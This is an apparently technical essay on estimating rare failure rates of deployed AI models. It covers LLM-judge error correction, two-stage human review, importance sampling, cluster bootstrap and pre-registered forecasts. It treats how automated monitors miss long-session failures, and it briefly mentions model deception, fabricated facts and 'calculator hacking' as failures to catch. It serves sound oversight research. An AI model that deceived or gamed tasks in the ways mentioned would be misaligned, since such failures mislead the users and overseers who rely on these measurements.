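*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem. Every day, the company uses a language model to estimate the share of views that goes to content that breaks its rules. Missed violations can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but false positives can raise it by any factor if violations are rare enough. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping the share of violations they catch above a set level.

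### Correcting for the judge's errors

Write q for the share of sessions that the judge flags, s for its sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. Flags come from failed and safe sessions, so q = s × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, with s and f estimated from human-labeled examples. The labeled set can contain a much higher share of failures than real use does, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether a session really failed.

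The correction works well for ordinary benchmark scores. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labeled responses are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. For rare failures, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, q is 0.1009% and f is 0.1%, and the formula gives the right answer. If the evaluator mistakenly uses 0.09% for f, the corrected rate is 12 in 100,000, and with 0.11% it is negative.

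The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(q) + p² × Var(s) + (1 − p)² × Var(f)] ÷ (s − f)².

When p is tiny, uncertainty about s barely affects the estimated rate, but uncertainty about f carries over to it almost in full. To keep the error from f below 10% of a 1-in-100,000 rate, people would have to label about 1.2 billion safe sessions. For the long stratum alone, where 1 in 1,000 sessions fails, they would have to label about 120,000, which is still too many to read.

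The correction is also uninformative when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders in conversations of five to nine user turns. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With q and f both estimated at zero, the corrected rate is zero whatever the sensitivity.

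In this case, the judge had flagged many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the final pass-or-fail check never used its notes or scores. An evaluator therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole pipeline, not just that of the judge.

### When a better model looks worse

Reusing a judge's error rates from one model for the next reduces the labeling needed, but it can reverse a comparison between the models, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Judges graded two models' answers to biology questions, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. With shared error rates, the corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

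Reusing the judge's old error rates is riskier when failures are rare. Suppose the old model fails in 100 of 100,000 long sessions and the new one in 85, but the new model's writing style raises the judge's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. An evaluator who reuses the old error rates would estimate 107 failures for the new model and conclude that it fails 7% more often than the old one, when it actually fails 15% less often.

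Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model and treating the corrected results with caution when s − f is small or differs between models. That check isn't enough for rare failures. In the example, the comparison is wrong even though s − f is excellent for both models, at about 0.9.

### Two-stage review

Human review can remove most of the false positives. In two-stage review, people check every session that the judge flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. The failure rate in a stratum is then

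(confirmed flags ÷ sessions) + (share unflagged) × (failures found among unflagged sessions ÷ unflagged sessions checked).

This formula doesn't use the judge's false-positive rate. In the 35-million-turn design, people would read about 190 flagged long sessions and 1,000 flagged short ones. At one minute per turn, that would take roughly 1,000 hours.

Moore and colleagues carried out the first half of this procedure for two sensitive labels in their logs of delusional conversations. Two researchers read every user message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. The logs contain well over 100,000 user messages, so the model's false-positive rate must have been far below 0.1%, yet 38% of its flags for violent thoughts were wrong.

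Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 2% of the false flags, the 1,000 false flags among short sessions would add about 20 apparent failures to the one real failure, and the overall estimate would nearly triple. A second reviewer who made independent mistakes would reduce the 20 to fewer than one, but both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes on borderline cases. At Pinterest, experts usually find that the labeling model's false positives are close to the policy line. The evaluator should therefore define borderline cases before the review starts.

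The unflagged sessions are harder to deal with. Of the 100,000 long sessions, the judge leaves 99,810 unflagged, and ten of those are failures. Reading 2,000 of the unflagged transcripts would take 10,000 hours and would probably find no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 150 missed failures, which is more than the true total of 100.

Reviewers can do better by sampling unflagged sessions according to how suspicious they look and then reweighting, as in importance sampling. Dobi and colleagues did this with a separate risk score at Pinterest, which raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 for three kinds of violation. But favoring high scores too strongly can widen the interval. In their simulation, weighting the sampling by the score narrowed the interval by 46%, while weighting it by the score's fourth power gave an interval 2.9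 times as wide as weighting by the score did, because a few large weights dominated the estimate.

The evaluator can also measure the judge's sensitivity on known failures. If the judge flags 180 of 200 known failures, its sensitivity is 90%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The evaluator can then divide the 90 confirmed long-session failures by 0.9 to estimate a total of 100. This takes much less reading, but it assumes that the judge flags unknown failures as often as known ones. If the known failures come from red-teaming and are unusually blatant, the estimate will be too low.

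### How well do judges read long transcripts?

A judge's error rates probably change with session length. If it wrongly flags 1 safe turn in 100,000, it will flag about 0.005% of safe five-turn sessions and 0.3% of safe 300-turn ones. It may also miss more failures when the evidence is spread over many turns.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding and computer-use agents whose runs averaged about 30 steps and went up to 200. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to find it. No model found it in more than 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs or 32.3% of failed computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model either flagged too many successful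 runs or missed too many failed ones.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) shows a similar decline. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, models' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points at labeling steps and by 11 to 22 points at finding the first error.

Both tests mostly concern ordinary mistakes, such as a flawed plan, which may be easier or harder to recognize than deception. Newer judges may also do better. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labeled runs, and it located mistakes better than the much larger judges, so models can learn this task. But the difficulty also appears in much shorter sessions. In the food-ordering study, the automatic check was worst at defects that depend on several turns, such as an order that no longer matches what the customer agreed to.

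The evaluator therefore needs the judge's error rates for each length band separately. If the judge catches 90% of failures in short sessions but only 60% in long ones, using 90% for both would make the overall estimate about 30% too low.

### Counting people instead of sessions

Failures also cluster. In Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Counting whole sessions rather than steps accounts for clusters within a session, but not for users who have many failing sessions.

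If every user contributes m sessions, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two sessions of the same user. Suppose the 100,000 long sessions come from 5,000 people with 20 sessions each, and ρ is 0.05. This means that if one of a person's sessions fails, any other has about a 5% chance of failing, instead of 0.1%. The variance nearly doubles, and a 10% standard error becomes 14%.

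In practice, users contribute different numbers of sessions and nobody knows ρ. The evaluator can avoid both problems with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples users.

1. Draw users at random with replacement, as many as the data contain, and keep all of each drawn user's sessions, both short and long.
2. Draw a new value for the judge's sensitivity, to reflect the limited number of known failures behind it.
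3. Recompute the rate in each stratum and then the overall rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this procedure to measure how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its judge compared 65,704 pairs of comments, but the bootstrap resampled the 82 papers they came from, because pairs from one paper aren't independent. Each round also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives it labels correctly) and used them in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

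The evaluator should resample the characters or scripts when using simulated users. When using replay, the evaluator should group continuations of the same prefix together, and also group all the prefixes from one person.

The bootstrap works badly when very few users have failures. If all the failures come from one user, about 37% of the resamples will leave that user out and give a rate of zero. If there are no failures, every resample gives zero, so the evaluator should instead apply the rule of three to the number of users.

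Suppose that in the 35-million-turn design, people confirm 90 failures in long sessions and one in a short session. Suppose also that the judge's sensitivity is 90% and that clustering nearly doubles the variance for long sessions. The estimate is still 1.1 per 100,000. The 95% interval, which uses exact limits for the one short-session failure, is about 0.8 to 1.7.

### What the interval leaves out

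A larger sample would narrow this interval but wouldn't reduce several other possible errors. Dobi and colleagues find that for many of Pinterest's policies, daily changes in the estimates come less from sampling error than from ambiguous cases and shifts in what people post, neither of which labeling more items would reduce.

The share of long sessions and the realism of the simulated users are both uncertain, and the judge may miss failures in long sessions more often than it did in the test on known failures. These errors can easily be larger than the sampling error. Nobody has a reliable probability distribution for them, so the evaluator can instead recompute the rate under several explicit assumptions.

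| Assumption | Failures per 100,000 sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Central estimate | 1.1 |
| Long sessions are 0.5% of use, not 1% | 0.6 |
| Long sessions are 2% of use | 2.1 |
| Judge catches 60% of long failures, not 90% | 1.6 |
| Model fails half as often with simulated users as with real ones | 2.2 |
| Model fails twice as often with simulated users | 0.6 |
| All the assumptions that lower the rate | 0.3 |
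| All the assumptions that raise it | 6.2 |

The sampling interval covers a factor of two, and the scenarios cover a factor of about 20. The extreme rows aren't the ends of a 95% interval, because they require several errors in the same direction, but they can still inform a decision. If the developer would accept ten failures per 100,000 sessions, every row is within the limit. If the limit is two, the whole sampling interval is below it, but the true rate would be above it if long sessions were twice as common as assumed, or if simulated users halved the failure rate. The developer should therefore study those two assumptions before running more sessions.

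The assumptions should come from data where possible. The highest and lowest monthly shares of long sessions in the past year give a range for that share. To estimate the simulator's bias, the evaluator can compare simulated and real rates of a more common failure, although the bias may be different for rare failures.

The table leaves out undiscovered kinds of failure because no judge is looking for them. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind would have to be for their audit to find it, assuming the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing at least one, which gave a threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000 replies.

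At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average. For the one million short sessions in the example, the same rule gives a threshold of 2 per 100,000. An unknown kind of failure with a rate just below this threshold could nearly triple the overall rate, and the audit might still miss it. The threshold is also valid only if the audit never overlooks a failure that appears ten times, and the evidence for this is one retrospective success with calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior.

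### Testing the estimator on common failures

An evaluator can't check an estimate of 1 in 100,000 by counting, but can test the same estimator on a milder failure that occurs in, say, 3% of long sessions. The evaluator first counts these failures to get an accurate rate, then repeats the estimate many times with small samples and checks how often the 95% intervals contain that rate. If only 70% do, the error bars are too narrow.

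Kim and colleagues used a check like this for their importance sampling on mathematics problems. Their main comparison with plain sampling includes only settings where the 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. PosteriorBench, the set of tasks with known probabilities, allows similar tests on single responses. Long sessions have no equivalent, so the evaluator would have to build one.

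Comparing estimators also requires a decision about which errors are worse. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true rate q with the penalty

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates, and the two are penalized about equally at α = 1.5. At α = 2, with ε close to zero, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is about five times the penalty for one ten times too high. The best estimator in their tests could change with α, so an evaluator should choose α before seeing the results.

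### Two methods, one target

Comparing two methods on the same failure can reveal errors in either. Suppose splitting gives a rate of 80 failures per 100,000 long sessions, with a standard error of 10, and a stratified count gives 130, with a standard error of 15. The difference is 50, with a standard error of √(10² + 15²) ≈ 18. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so at least one of the methods is probably biased or has too narrow an error bar.

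Pinterest makes a similar check whenever it updates the risk score that guides its sampling, running the estimate with the old and new scores to see whether the results agree. Because of the reweighting, a worse score should widen the interval without moving the estimate. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, a badly degraded score widened the interval by 63% but moved the average estimate by 0.2%.

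Agreement between estimates is less informative when their methods share a weakness. Two estimates that use the same judge and simulated users will both be wrong if the judge misses a kind of failure or the users never provoke it.

### Fixing the forecast before release

The most demanding check is to fix a forecast before release and score it against real use afterwards. For their GPT-5.4 forecasts, Williams and colleagues also fixed the failure categories, the dates and the scoring rule in advance. If N real replies contain K failures, a forecast p receives the penalty

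−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)].

A forecast gets a lower penalty if it makes the observed count more probable.

Setting the rule in advance made later errors easier to see. One registered input mistakenly gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. This made the comparison forecast, which assumed that rates would stay the same, look worse than it was. With the registered numbers, the simulation had seemed better than this forecast on average, though not significantly (p = 0.20). That advantage disappeared after the correction.

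This scoring rule also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. If 100 of 100,000 real long sessions fail, a forecast of 200 adds about 31 points to the lowest possible penalty, while a forecast of 50 adds about 19. The rule corresponds to α = 1 in Parulekar and Liu's formula. A developer who is more worried about underestimates should choose a different rule.

Checking a forecast of rare failures against real use takes many sessions. In the running example, a million sessions after release would contain about 11 failures. If the forecast had been half the true rate, the probability of 11 or more failures under that forecast would be about 1 in 40. People would again have to review about 1,000 false flags to find those 11 failures.

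If the same automated judge labels the sessions before and after release, the forecast can look accurate even if the judge misses half the failures both times. To test the rate itself, people also have to review a sample of the real sessions, including some that the judge labeled safe.
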